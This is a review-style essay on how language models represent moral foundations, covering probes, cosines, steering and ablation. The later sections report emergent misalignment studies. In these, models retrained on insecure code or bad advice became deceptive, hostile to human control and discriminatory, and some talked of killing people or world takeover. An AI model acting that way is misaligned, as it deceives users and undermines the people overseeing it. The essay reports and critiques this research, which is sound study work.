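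The other common method trains a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes

$$P(\text{cheating}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until the probability is near 1 for texts about cheating and near 0 for the contrast set. The direction is $w$, again scaled to length 1. A probe gives more weight to the differences that reliably separate the two sets. A difference of means includes everything that differs between them on average. Suppose two numbers in the activations each differ by 2 on average, but within each set the first has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 4. The difference of means weights them equally. The best linear classifier for normally distributed data divides each difference by that number's variance within each set, so it weights the first four times as heavily as the second.

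### Cosines and projections

The usual measure of how close two directions are is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In the example, the cosine between cruelty and cheating is .5 with the neutral contrast and −1 when each is contrasted with the other. If a researcher contrasts each of five foundations with the other four, the cosines average about −.25 regardless of what the model has learned. The same arithmetic lowers the correlations between corrected Schwartz values. In a space with 2,048 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within about .02 of zero, so even a small positive cosine can be well above chance.

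A correlation needs sentences as well as directions. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the sentences' activations, their projections on the two directions correlate at

$$r=\frac{u^{\top}\Sigma v}{\sqrt{(u^{\top}\Sigma u)(v^{\top}\Sigma v)}}$$

This equals the cosine if the activations vary equally and independently in all directions, which they generally don't.

A high correlation between projections on two directions doesn't show that the directions nearly coincide. Suppose a model has a moral direction and a grammatical direction with a cosine of .4. A sentence's activations are $M$ times the moral direction plus $G$ times the grammatical one, where $M$ and $G$ are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 3 and 1. The projections are then $M+.4G$ on the moral direction and $.4M+G$ on the grammatical one, and they correlate at .85, more than twice the cosine. Morality accounts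 for 59% of the variance in the grammatical projection, while grammar accounts for only 2% of the variance in the moral one.

### Do the foundations have separate directions?

The two most detailed studies both find separate directions for the moral foundations, but they differ greatly on how distinct those directions are. Yu and colleagues extracted a direction for each foundation from 14 models, using the difference of means between moral scenarios and breaches of mere convention. They used about 200 one-sentence scenarios per foundation, most of which GPT-5-mini wrote and experts checked. They then projected Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation onto these directions. In all seven base models, posts about each of the five foundations scored higher on the matching direction than posts without moral content.

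The separation is modest, however. In the median base model, a random post about authority scores higher than a random non-moral post 61% of the time, and a random post about loyalty does so 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These figures somewhat overstate the separation, because the researchers used the best layer among those where the difference had the expected sign. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the difference had the wrong sign in a third of the layers.

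Reblitz-Richardson got much better separation with linear probes, which reached 100% accuracy for all six foundations (including liberty) at their best layers. The test material probably explains the difference. The probes learned from 32 pairs per foundation, each a moral sentence and a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic, and the test used more pairs of the same kind. Yu and colleagues' directions had to carry over from short scenarios to ordinary posts, which is harder.

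Reblitz-Richardson also compared the probes' weights, because probes can be accurate even when their directions are close together. In OLMo-2 1B, a small model from the research institute Ai2, the average cosine between foundations is .26, an angle of about 75 degrees. With the same method, six non-moral concepts (sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic) average .013. The foundations therefore seem distinct but appear to share something that the other concepts lack.

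The component that the six moral topics share may not be morality. Moral sentences are often emotionally charged, and Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the study does not control for this. The study also compares six topics from one domain with six concepts from different domains. Six kinds of illness or crime would probably share a component too, so a fairer control would use several topics from a single non-moral domain.

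A more serious problem appeared when Reblitz-Richardson extracted the directions again in a larger model, OLMo-2 7B, from five of the published vignettes per foundation. The old and new directions for the same foundation had cosines of only .07 (authority) to .21 (liberty), while directions for different foundations from the original sentences had an average cosine of .41 by the same method. The choice of sentences therefore mattered more than the choice of foundation. This is partly because five vignettes give noisy directions, and all the cosines are above chance. But a researcher who finds that care lies near sanctity should check whether this still holds with other sentences.

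The directions also capture little of what happens when foundations conflict. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on dilemmas, such as one in which a nurse breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. At the best layer, the directions of the two conflicting foundations accounted for an average of 12% of a dilemma's direction, compared with 4% for unrelated foundations. Much of the remainder may come from the difference between short statements and stories. When Reblitz-Richardson compared the dilemmas only within the space of the six foundation directions, the dilemmas grouped with the foundations they involved.

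### Which foundations lie close together

Moral Foundations Theory predicts that care and fairness group together, separately from loyalty, authority and sanctity. Reblitz-Richardson tested this by adding liberty to care and fairness, the individualizing group, and comparing the average cosine within groups with the average between groups. The difference was close to zero at every layer, with p-values from .40 to .80. But six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even if the predicted split had been the clearest of the ten, the p-value could not have fallen below .10, which is above the usual 5% significance level.

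The published cosines are more informative than the test. At layer 7, they average .265 within the predicted groups and .260 between them. The difference is small largely because liberty's direction lies closer to authority (.32) than to care (.22). Without liberty, the averages are .283 and .241, and the predicted division is the second clearest of the ten possible ones. The clearest puts care and sanctity on one side, and fairness, loyalty and authority on the other. The same two divisions come first and second at layer 15.

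This helps to explain why Reblitz-Richardson found care and sanctity in the same cluster at 10 of 16 layers. They may be grouped together because each is far from the other foundations. At both layer 7 and layer 15, they have the two lowest average cosines with the other foundations. This is more likely than Reblitz-Richardson's suggestion that they cluster because both concern protection, of people in one case and sacred things in the other. The cosine between them is below average at all three layers with published figures (.23 against an average of .26 at layer 7).

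Yu and colleagues found much the same arrangement with a different measure. They projected posts about two foundations onto a direction that contrasts them, then measured the distance between the two groups' scores in units of the spread within each group. Loyalty and authority almost overlapped in all 14 models, with distances from .06 to .27. Sanctity was separate in 12 models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, authority was .82 from sanctity but only .07 from loyalty. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, as it is at all three layers in Reblitz-Richardson's tables.

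A small distance could also mean that the direction transfers poorly to Reddit posts, and the directions detected loyalty less well than any other foundation. But the overall arrangement is more credible because Reblitz-Richardson found a similar one using other models, sentences and methods. In this arrangement, loyalty and authority are close together, fairness is near them, and care and sanctity are further out.

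Yu and colleagues note that this contradicts the division into individualizing and binding groups, and they compare the position of fairness with findings from some non-WEIRD samples. A simpler explanation is that the fairness vignettes mostly describe cheating and shirking, which violate proportionality more than equality, and Americans' answers to the newer questionnaire also group proportionality with loyalty and authority. So the position of fairness doesn't make the models less American, but the isolation of sanctity is harder to reconcile with the American pattern.

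### When morality and grammar mix

None of these cosines has a human counterpart, because nobody has measured the angle between care and fairness in people. Cho and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing kinds of value that people clearly distinguish. Their 68 sentences describe 17 acts, from very good to very bad, each in four versions with more and more grammatical errors. About 41 people rated each sentence for morality, and others rated it for grammar. The two sets of ratings were almost uncorrelated (.05), as mentioned earlier.

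In several models, moral and grammatical ratings are entangled, with correlations reaching .46 in Qwen2.5 7B and .40 in Gemma 3 27B. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, while people gave it 8.22.

To look for this entanglement in the activations, Cho and colleagues found a moral direction by subtracting the average for 48 sentences about bad acts from the average for 48 about good ones. They found a grammatical direction in a similar way. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between the 68 sentences' projections on the two directions was .75 at the layer where it was highest. Moral content affected the grammatical projections, but grammatical errors hardly affected the moral ones. The models' answers showed the same asymmetry. Cho and colleagues suggest that training puts more emphasis on moral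 value. A possible mechanism is that moral content may change the activations more than a missing verb ending does, and so dominate the projections on the grammatical direction, as the larger source of variation did in the earlier worked example.

Newer and larger models mostly don't make this mistake in their answers. Claude Opus 4.6's grammar ratings correlate with people's moral ratings at .06 and GPT-5.4's at .07, about the same as people's own grammar ratings do. But a model can answer correctly and still have mixed activations. Qwen3 32B's grammar ratings show no sign of moral influence (.04), although Cho and colleagues report entanglement in its activations.

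They suspect that the closed models are similar inside, because embeddings from OpenAI and Google also show entanglement. This evidence is weak because the supposed grammatical direction in these embeddings barely detects grammar, so it can't show whether grammar and morality are mixed. Projections of OpenAI's embeddings on that direction correlate at .68 with people's moral ratings but only .14 with their grammar ratings. For Google's embeddings, the correlation with grammar ratings is −.09.

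The study also covers economic value, using sentences that mention a cheap or expensive object in the background of a good or bad act. Gemma 3 4B's economic ratings, for example, correlate at .89 with its own moral ratings and at .03 with the object's price. But Cho and colleagues used the objects' prices as the standard and didn't ask people to rate these sentences, so only the grammar results compare models with people. Some people might also be unsure whether to rate the watch or the kidney donation when a sentence mentions both.

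### Removing the moral direction

Cho and colleagues then changed the activations to see whether moral content causes the errors. Directional ablation subtracts a sentence's component along a direction $\hat d$:

$$x'=x-\alpha\,\hat d\,(\hat d\cdot x)$$

With $\alpha=1$ (single ablation) the component disappears, and with $\alpha=2$ (double ablation) it changes sign. The researchers used double ablation because single ablation didn't work reliably even on the models' moral judgments. Double ablation of the moral direction in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B made the model's grammar ratings more accurate and raised the correlation between its economic ratings and actual prices from .20 to as much as .55. Moral ratings became less accurate, while ratings of unrelated qualities such as the size of animals didn't change significantly.

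So moral information does interfere with the other judgments, at least in this model and the two others that gave similar results. But the interference can't all come from a single direction. In the worked example, single ablation would leave a grammatical projection of $.84G$, with no moral content. Double ablation would leave $-.4M+.68G$, which is at least as contaminated as before, but with the opposite sign. Yet double ablation helped in practice, which suggests that moral information also reaches the grammar ratings by other routes and that the reversed component partly cancels it. Deleting one moral direction may therefore leave much of a model's moral information in place.

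Researchers could use the same design for the moral foundations. They would write sentences in which cruelty and cheating vary independently, ask people to rate each sentence on both, and compare the correlation between the two ratings with the model's correlation across the same sentences. This would show whether a model merges harm categories that people distinguish.

### Virtues and vices in the same place

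A direction for care could represent kindness as opposed to cruelty, or anything to do with people's suffering. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) separated the two sides of each foundation in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*. They drew on prototype theory, the idea that people organize a concept around its most typical examples. Murder, for instance, is a more typical harm than a slap. They used a collection of human judgments of everyday acts to form ten categories, including care, harm, fairness and cheating. They calculated an act's typicality by scaling its moral judgment from 0 to 1 and multiplying that by a score for how much people agree.

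They ran 16,135 acts through 23 models and subtracted the average activations of all acts. The prototype of a category is the average for its most typical members. Opposite categories might be expected to have opposite prototypes, but the cosines vary widely:

| Foundation | Mean cosine between virtue and vice | Models with a positive cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Authority–subversion | .65 | 21 of 23 |
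| Care–harm | .31 | 18 of 23 |
| Fairness–cheating | −.29 | 4 of 23 |
| Loyalty–betrayal | −.56 | 2 of 23 |
| Sanctity–degradation | −.75 | 0 of 23 |

The cosines don't quite support Li and colleagues' conclusion that most models fail to separate care from harm and respect for authority from subversion. Obeying a boss and defying a boss both involve bosses, unlike most other acts, so their prototypes will be similar relative to the average act. A cosine of .65 still leaves an angle of about 49 degrees, enough for a network to tell the two apart. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, confuses morality with grammar, but its moral ratings in Cho and colleagues' study correlate at .97 with people's. A more cautious conclusion is that a moral category's position depends a lot on its subject matter, and more so for authority than for sanctity. This could also help explain why loyalty and authority lie so close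 together in other studies, since both often involve teams, families and workplaces.

The models also captured typicality only weakly. The correlation between an act's typicality and its closeness to the prototype averaged .37 at each model's best layer and never exceeded .55. However, each judgment came from a single annotator. If one annotator's scores had a reliability of .50, even a perfect model could reach a correlation of only .71.

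### Why the cosines differ so much

The range of published cosines partly reflects differences between models, but the method can change them just as much. Reblitz-Richardson's own results show how far, since most of them come from a single small model:

| Concepts | Contrast texts | Method | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six non-moral concepts | A matched neutral partner for each sentence | Probe | .013 |
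| Six foundations, first layer | Matched partners | Probe | .22 |
| Six foundations, layer 7 | Matched partners | Probe | .26 |
| Six foundations, first layer | Matched partners | Difference of means | .41 |
| Six non-moral concepts | One pool of neutral sentences for all | Probe | .53 |
| Six foundations from vignettes, larger model | One set of neutral sentences for all | Difference of means | .62 |

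At the first layer, changing only the extraction method moves the average cosine between moral foundations from .22 to .41. The choice of contrast texts matters even more. When all six non-moral concepts share a pool of neutral sentences, their directions are more similar than the moral directions extracted with matched partners, because each direction then includes whatever distinguishes the neutral pool from everything else. An average cosine of .26 between moral foundations is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the contrast set and the method.

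The other studies differ in the same respects. Yu and colleagues contrast moral violations with unconventional behaviour, Cho and colleagues contrast good acts with bad ones, and Li and colleagues contrast each category with the average act, so a "moral direction" means something different in each study. Comparisons within one study, such as whether fairness is closer to care or to authority, are safer because the method is the same for every pair, and they are also the findings that recur across studies.

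### Before and after instruction tuning

Yu and colleagues, Cho and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all found moral directions in base models, though they disagree about how much instruction tuning changes.

Yu and colleagues report large changes after tuning that differ by model family. For each foundation, they found the layer where the base model separated it best and measured the tuned version at the same layer. Separation of care rose by .35 in Llama-3.1-8B and separation of sanctity by .25 in Mistral-7B, but separation of all five foundations fell in Qwen2.5-7B, by .09 to .34. The increases are more convincing than the decreases. The researchers chose each layer because the base model scored highest there, so the tuned model would tend to score lower at that layer even if tuning had only moved the information to another one.

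In three of the tuned models, fairness, loyalty and authority also formed a particularly tight group. Yu and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards compliance. That is plausible, but results from three models aren't enough to rule out other effects of the same training.

Li and colleagues found that base and tuned versions in a model family generally followed similar curves from layer to layer. The two results are compatible if tuning mainly changes how strongly a foundation stands out and leaves the arrangement mostly unchanged. Tuning also doesn't create the overlap between morality and grammar, because Cho and colleagues found it in all three base models they checked for it. Pre-training is therefore the first place to look for the source of a model's moral links.

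### Steering from authority toward care

Directions can also be used to change a model's answers. In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model answers a question:

$$x'=x+\alpha\,\hat d$$

Yu and colleagues limited the vector they added to 20% of the activations' usual length, and adding it hardly affected performance on a general knowledge test. In 68 of 70 cases, steering toward a moral foundation raised the model's score on that foundation's questions almost in proportion to the amount added.

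The researchers also tested whether the effects spread to related attitudes. They used a direction that runs from authority to care, and asked the models about their political views and Schwartz's values. They predicted that concern for others (universalism, benevolence and a combined score) would rise, that tradition, conformity and a combined conservation score would fall, and that the models would describe themselves as more liberal. The predictions about values were correct in 64 of 84 cases (76%), but the one about politics was correct in only 4 of 14 models.

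The 76% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 84 cases aren't independent. The combined scores are averages that include values also counted separately. The direction also moves the model toward care and away from authority at the same time. The fall in tradition and conformity could come entirely from the move away from authority, since people's views on authority are closely correlated with their views on tradition and obedience. Steering along care and authority separately would show which was responsible.

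Yu and colleagues suggest that the political result was poor because it depended on one question and because tuning discourages models from taking political positions. The second explanation fits the four tuned models whose answers didn't move measurably. But six other models moved in the wrong direction, and four of those were base models, which have had no such tuning.

Yu and colleagues also planned to compare Western with Chinese models. They don't report the comparison, but their results for individual models allow a count:

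| Family | Developer | Correct predictions about values | Correct predictions about politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (4 models) | Western | 24 of 24 | 0 of 4 |
| Mistral (2 models) | Western | 6 of 12 | 1 of 2 |
| Qwen2.5 (6 models) | Chinese | 31 of 36 | 3 of 6 |
| Qwen3 (2 models) | Chinese | 3 of 12 | 0 of 2 |

The Western models get 83% of the value predictions right and the Chinese models 71%. But model families within each group differ far more than the two groups do, and all six of Mistral's correct predictions come from its tuned model. There is no sign of a cultural divide here, though using only English material would make one harder to find.

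### From a cosine to a correlation between people

The cosine between care and fairness compares two directions in one network, while the correlation between them in a country describes how people differ from each other. A cosine of .26 therefore doesn't mean that the model resembles a country where the two correlate at .26. Treating the two numbers as comparable requires a theory of how one produces the other.

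One possible theory starts with a person who judges a kind of wrong by taking the inner product of the network's direction for it and a personal list of weights. If the weights vary between people with covariance matrix $C$, judgments of two wrongs with directions $u$ and $v$ correlate at

$$r=\frac{u^{\top}C\,v}{\sqrt{(u^{\top}C\,u)(v^{\top}C\,v)}}$$

This is the formula for projected sentences with people's weights in place of sentences' activations. The correlation equals the cosine only if people differ equally and independently in every direction, and real people don't. If religious upbringing makes people stricter about both disloyalty and impurity, judgments of the two will correlate even if their directions are at right angles. For example, judgments with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose cosine is 0, have a correlation of 0 in a population whose two weights are unrelated and .5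 in one whose weights correlate at .5.

So even on this favourable theory, a table of cosines alone can't identify a country, because the differences between countries could lie entirely in $C$. To test the theory, a researcher could estimate each respondent's weights from half of a questionnaire, then use the model's directions to predict the correlations in the other half. These predictions would have to be better than those from ordinary sentence embeddings, because otherwise the directions might only be capturing similar wording.

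Correlations across sentences offer a more direct comparison with a country. Egyptians and Americans could rate the same sentences for cruelty, unfairness and impurity, and the researcher could correlate each country's average ratings across sentences. The researcher could then compare each set of correlations with those among a model's projections of the same sentences. This would show whose concepts of cruelty and impurity the model's resemble, for instance whether the impure acts that Egyptians consider cruel also score as cruel in the model. It wouldn't show whether the model has learned which Egyptians are strict about both.

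### One basis for morality or several

Yu and colleagues also conclude that separate directions for the foundations support the pluralist side of an older dispute about human morality. According to Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray's theory of dyadic morality, people judge an act wrong to the extent that they perceive someone harming someone else. On this view, an impure act without an obvious victim seems wrong because people still perceive harm in it, perhaps to the person who does it or to society. Pluralists, including proponents of Moral Foundations Theory, hold that impurity or disloyalty can make an act wrong in its own right.

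These results give pluralists some support, because a single direction shared by all the foundations would have weakened the claim that language reflects several moral concerns. The cosines are also some evidence against a simple version of the harm theory. If perceived harm were the component that the foundations share, the direction for care and harm should be the most central. In Reblitz-Richardson's tables it is the least central of the six, with an average cosine of .23 with the others at layer 7, compared with .29 for loyalty and authority.

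But the harm theory allows that people can tell disloyalty from impurity, and claims only that both seem wrong for the same reason. A network could easily have separate directions for the two subjects even if it represents both as wrong for one reason. Reblitz-Richardson's probes also detected tense and grammatical number just as well as the moral foundations, so their success doesn't show that the foundations are the basis of moral judgment. The foundations don't seem to be the main way the model sorts moral sentences, either. When Reblitz-Richardson had an algorithm group the activations without labels, the groups had almost nothing to do with the foundations (an agreement of .03 at best, where 1 is perfect).

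Counting directions can't show how many moral foundations there are. Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many narrower features, only a few of which are active at once. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the features related to care included separate ones for physical suffering and emotional distress, so if being separable were enough to make something a foundation, care would count as at least two.

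Yu and colleagues say in an appendix that the arrangement of the foundations isn't a direct test of the theory as an account of human morality. This caveat is more convincing than their main conclusion, because the models learned from what people write, including their stated reasons for condemning things, and people may not know or report their real reasons. Pluralists and harm theorists also wrote some of that text.

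A better test would examine what determines a model's judgment that an act is wrong. If the harm theory describes the model, projections on a direction for perceived harm should predict how severely it judges impure acts, and adding the sanctity direction should improve the prediction little. Removing the harm direction should also make the model more lenient about impurity and disloyalty as well as cruelty. If pluralism describes the model, its judgments of impurity and disloyalty should stay mostly the same after the removal. The harm direction would have to come from people's ratings of how harmful each act seems, because the theory is about perceived harm, which a direction extracted from scenes of physical injury would miss.

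## Testing which harms change together when a model is retrained

Two harms with similar directions may not both change under training, so a more direct test is to train a model on one kind of misconduct and measure which other kinds become more common. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered by accident that the effect can be very broad. After they trained GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws, it answered some questions unrelated to code by talking about killing people or taking over the world. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that its frequency depended heavily on the questions. The rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

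The content of the training matters. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports broad misbehaviour after training on bad advice in various domains, but not after training on good advice in the same domains. Showing which harms change together, however, requires separate results for many kinds of training and many kinds of test, rather than a single rate of misbehaviour.

### The transfer matrix

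Write $r_j$ for how often a model commits misconduct $j$ before the training, and $r_j^{(i)}$ for how often it does so after training on misconduct $i$. The transfer from $i$ to $j$ is

$$T_{ij}=r_j^{(i)}-r_j$$

The full table, with one row per kind of training and one column per kind of test, is a transfer matrix. Transfer can differ by direction, unlike a correlation, which is by definition the same in both directions. Training on violence might increase lying, because violent schemes usually involve lies, even if training on lying does not increase violence.

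Harm can also spread more in one direction than the other because one kind of training has weaker effects overall. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing). They trained models on harmful answers from one of the 12 combinations at a time and tested them on all 12. In a related experiment, "student" models learned from a retrained "teacher". Students of a teacher trained on medical tutoring gave harmful answers to 25.8% of sports summarizing prompts. In the opposite direction, from sports summarizing to medical tutoring, the rate was 8.5%. But training on sports summarizing had weak effects everywhere. It produced harmful answers to 24.5% of sports summarizing prompts, while training on medical tutoring produced them for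 65.2% of medical tutoring prompts.

To compare a transfer matrix with a table of correlations, one can divide out these differences in strength:

$$s_{ij}=\sqrt{\frac{T_{ij}\,T_{ji}}{T_{ii}\,T_{jj}}}$$

Like a correlation, $s_{ij}$ is the same in both directions. It equals 1 if each entry in the matrix is the strength of the training multiplied by how easily the test prompts draw out harmful answers. It is about .37 for the two combinations above, but this figure is rough because the published rates include any harmful answers the model gave before the training.

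### Misconduct spreads along tasks more than subjects

Askin and colleagues found that the task affected the rate of harmful answers more than the subject did. For OLMo-3-7B, the average rate across all 12 tests ranged from 24.2% after training on summarizing to 62.7% after training on tutoring. By subject, it ranged only from 45.5% to 47.9%. Harmful answers were also usually most frequent when the test used the same task as the training.

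Some entries show the opposite pattern. Students of the medical tutoring teacher gave harmful answers to 74.8% of medical advice prompts, which share the teacher's subject, but only 45.2% of finance tutoring prompts, which share its task. This is probably partly because medical advice is easier to get harmfully wrong. Students of the sports summarizing teacher, which shares neither subject nor task with these prompts, also gave harmful answers about twice as often on medical advice (22.2%) as on finance tutoring (10.5%). Advice and tutoring are also similar tasks, since both involve telling people what to do.

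Training on good answers had much more uniform effects. Good examples from almost any combination reduced harmful answers to nearly zero, whichever combination had caused them. Because these effects varied so little, they are of little use for comparing the model with a human population.

All the training answers are harmful in some way, but the 12 combinations don't sort them by kind of wrong, so the matrix can't show whether training a model to be cruel also makes it disloyal. It does show that the form of a request affects how misconduct spreads, which would be surprising if the model had learned only which wrongs go together.

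Askin and colleagues also found a similar pattern in a test with no moral content. They trained a small network from scratch on invented sequences of symbols. Each task had two valid answers, such as the first or the last item in a sequence, and the researchers labelled one of them "misaligned". They then retrained the network to give that answer for one task in one domain. The change spread to the same task in unrelated domains, where the labelled answer became 84 to 93 percentage points more common. It spread less to a task with a similar rule (59 to 78 points) and hardly at all to one with a different rule. So a narrow change can spread broadly even when the training data has nothing to do with right and wrong, although the spread in language models may have other causes.

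On the hardest task, the spread to other domains depended on the network's original training data. The spread was 20% of the effect in the trained domain when the labelled answer made up about a third of those data, and 37% when it made up all of them. If language models behave similarly, their pre-training text could affect how far misconduct spreads later.

### Predicting the spread from the original model

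Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tried to predict the spread before any retraining took place. They took 822 real user prompts that a model could answer harmfully and measured how far each was from the harmful training data in the original model's activations. If $h(x)$ is the list of activations for prompt $x$ and $\mu$ is the average list for the training prompts, the distance is

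$$d(x)=1-\cos(h(x),\mu)$$

They then retrained the model and had another model score its answers from 0 (benign) to 100 (evil). Across 12 combinations of models and training data, the Spearman correlation (which uses ranks instead of values) between a prompt's distance from the training data and its answer's score averaged −.73. Prompts closer to the training data therefore tended to get worse answers. Without retraining, the correlation was only −.07.

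Distance predicts individual answers less well than −.73 suggests. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, and appear to have correlated the averages. If the prompts' scores vary independently around a straight line, averaging 20 at a time turns a correlation of $r$ into roughly

$$r_{\text{group}}=\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2+(1-r^2)/20}}$$

A correlation of −.73 between group averages then corresponds to about −.23 for single prompts. Li and colleagues also report the result from each model's best layer, which makes the correlation a little stronger, though they found the relation at many layers. Distance predicts fairly well which regions of prompts will be affected, but it is a poor predictor of any particular answer.

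Open-ended prompts also leave more room for a harmful answer. In addition, they were closer to the training data for the three training sets that contained bad advice. They weren't closer for the fourth set, which contained insecure code, so closeness to the training data can't explain the whole result.

### Do different harms share a mechanism?

Disabling part of a network can show whether two types of harmful answer depend on the same parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) disabled at most about one parameter in 100,000, chosen for its role in harmful answers. Disabling parameters chosen using only one type of harm, such as malware, also sharply reduced harmful answers about other types, such as hate speech and physical injury. The models kept most of their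 general abilities.

This looks like strong evidence that the model groups different wrongs together, but the grouping may come from the companies that trained it. The shared parameters were much easier to separate from the rest of the network in models that had gone through safety training. The types of harm in the study are also ones companies train models to refuse. Disabling the parameters made models refuse harmless questions about finance more often. These results fit a mechanism organized around what models learn to refuse, which needn't match how any population links wrongs.

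Disabling the parameters behind harmful answers didn't prevent emergent misalignment, so it seems to depend on different ones. Orgad and colleagues found another small set of parameters that contributed to it, and this set was largely the same whether the model was trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured more kinds of misconduct, eight in all: deception, flattery, false statements, discrimination, abuse, hostility to human control, dangerous content and help with weapons of mass destruction. The researchers retrained eight open models on each of 13 datasets, producing 104 retrained models, and excluded test questions on the same subject as the training. A single dimension accounted for 77.5% of the variance in how much the behaviours changed. The formula for effective dimensions used earlier for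 survey answers implies a typical correlation of about .75 between two behaviours.

That mostly reflects differences between models rather than a general factor of wrongdoing. Domingues and colleagues subtracted the average effect of each training set before computing the correlations, so what remains is how differently the eight models changed when trained on the same data. Ministral-3-14B changed a great deal on most behaviours and Qwen3.8-27B on none, which is enough to make the behaviours correlate. The researchers suspect that their training method reached only part of Qwen3.8-27B's network, so this contrast may partly result from the method.

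Whether one kind of misconduct accompanies another depends on the differences between training sets, which are substantial and which the calculation removes. Models trained on insecure code and models trained on wrong mathematics both scored zero for misalignment on the eight standard questions from the original research, but the insecure-code models had become more discriminatory and the mathematics models more deceptive.

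Deception increased more than any other behaviour for nine of the 13 training sets. In Gemma-4-31B it rose by .425, while nothing else rose by more than .07. The scale exaggerates this increase because it measures a rise as a share of the gap between the starting rate and 100%. Gemma-4-31B was already deceptive in 70% of cases, so the actual increase was about 12 percentage points.

In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) also found that deception behaves differently, but in the opposite way. They steered a Llama model along features related to manipulation and disregard for rules. Its answers to short workplace and everyday scenarios became more exploitative, boastful and aggressive, while its willingness to deceive stayed at the minimum. The evidence is thin because the study used five runs of one model and only two scenarios about deception. A separate game about lying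 adds little, because the model's answers didn't change even when the researchers told it to play a manipulator.

The two deception scenarios are more informative than the game. Under the same instruction to play a manipulator, the average across all 12 scenarios reached 4.83 out of 5. If both deception scenarios had stayed at 1, the average could not have exceeded 4.33. So the answers to these scenarios can change, but steering did not change them. Neither study supports treating deception as just another symptom of general badness.

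### The overtraining objection

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that much of emergent misalignment results from training for too long. They had models complete 240 unfinished sentences, 30 in each of eight categories such as deception, violence, bias and power seeking. They compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code to isolate the effect of the harmful content. Only two of the 12 open models, both with over 200 billion parameters, were consistently worse after training on insecure code than on secure code. In the runs where misalignment appeared, the model had on average learned 93% of the coding task first, so stopping earlier would have avoided most of the misalignment while still teaching the model most of the task.

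Schreiber and Goldstein's results with medical advice limit the objection. Training on reckless advice made all 12 models worse, and stopping training early never prevented this while keeping at least 90% of what the models had learned. The researchers attribute the difference to the similarity between reckless medical advice and the test sentences about harm and safety. Their explanation is plausible, but it also means that the strongest result provides the least evidence about links between different wrongs.

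Even an avoidable side effect can reveal how a network is organized. If training on code eventually increases deception more than violence, that difference still needs explaining. The objection does create a problem for transfer matrices, because their entries depend on when training stops. One row may show broad effects only because that training continued further after the model had learned its task. A fair comparison would stop each run at the same level of success on its own task.

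In Schreiber and Goldstein's data, 13 runs became less truthful after training on insecure code and seven became misaligned on the 240 sentences, but only five did both. The reported percentages imply about 25 runs in total, so the correlation between the two outcomes is roughly .24. A researcher who checked only one outcome would often miss the other.

### Does misconduct go together in people?

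Psychologists describe a "dark core" of personality, a general tendency to pursue one's own gain while accepting or causing harm to others. It links three traits known as the Dark Triad: Machiavellianism (strategic manipulation), narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement) and psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness). In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) measured these traits in 318 adults, all native English speakers. Machiavellianism and psychopathy correlated more strongly with each other than either did with narcissism. The study used one sample and didn't compare cultures, so it can't show whether these correlations vary between populations as those between moral judgments do.

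The researchers then retrained seven language models towards each trait and tested them on a questionnaire that shared no statements with the training data. Their published averages are enough to build a small transfer matrix. The entries are increases on a five-point scale:

| Trained towards | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 1.49 | .95 | 1.70 |
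| Narcissism | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.20 |
| Psychopathy | 1.23 | .79 | 1.42 |

The formula for $s_{ij}$ gives a link of .99 between Machiavellianism and psychopathy, while narcissism's links with them are .81 and .80. The closest pair in the models is also the closest in people. This match is encouraging, but with three pairs it would happen by chance one time in three. Questionnaires on the two traits also cover similar topics, such as manipulating others, so similar wording could produce the same result.

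Lulla and colleagues draw another, weaker parallel. In a game with money at stake, lying predicted narcissism in people, and the language models trained towards narcissism lied most. But the statistical model for human narcissism predicted held-out participants less accurately than guessing the average would have (R² = −.09), so there may be no human pattern for the language models to match.

These human data, mostly self-descriptions, cover what people do, feel and want, whereas the moral foundations surveys measure what people value or condemn. The two kinds of data can have different correlations. For example, many people who condemn both lying and theft commit only one of them.

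In models, too, conduct can change without a matching change in moral judgment. After Orgad and colleagues disabled the parameters behind harmful answers, the models could still recognize harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. But retraining can affect both. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) gave the newer moral foundations questionnaire to models after harmful retraining. Models trained on trivia questions moved towards rejecting the foundations, most clearly care, while models trained on code moved less, and less consistently. A transfer matrix for misconduct therefore can't replace one for moral judgments.

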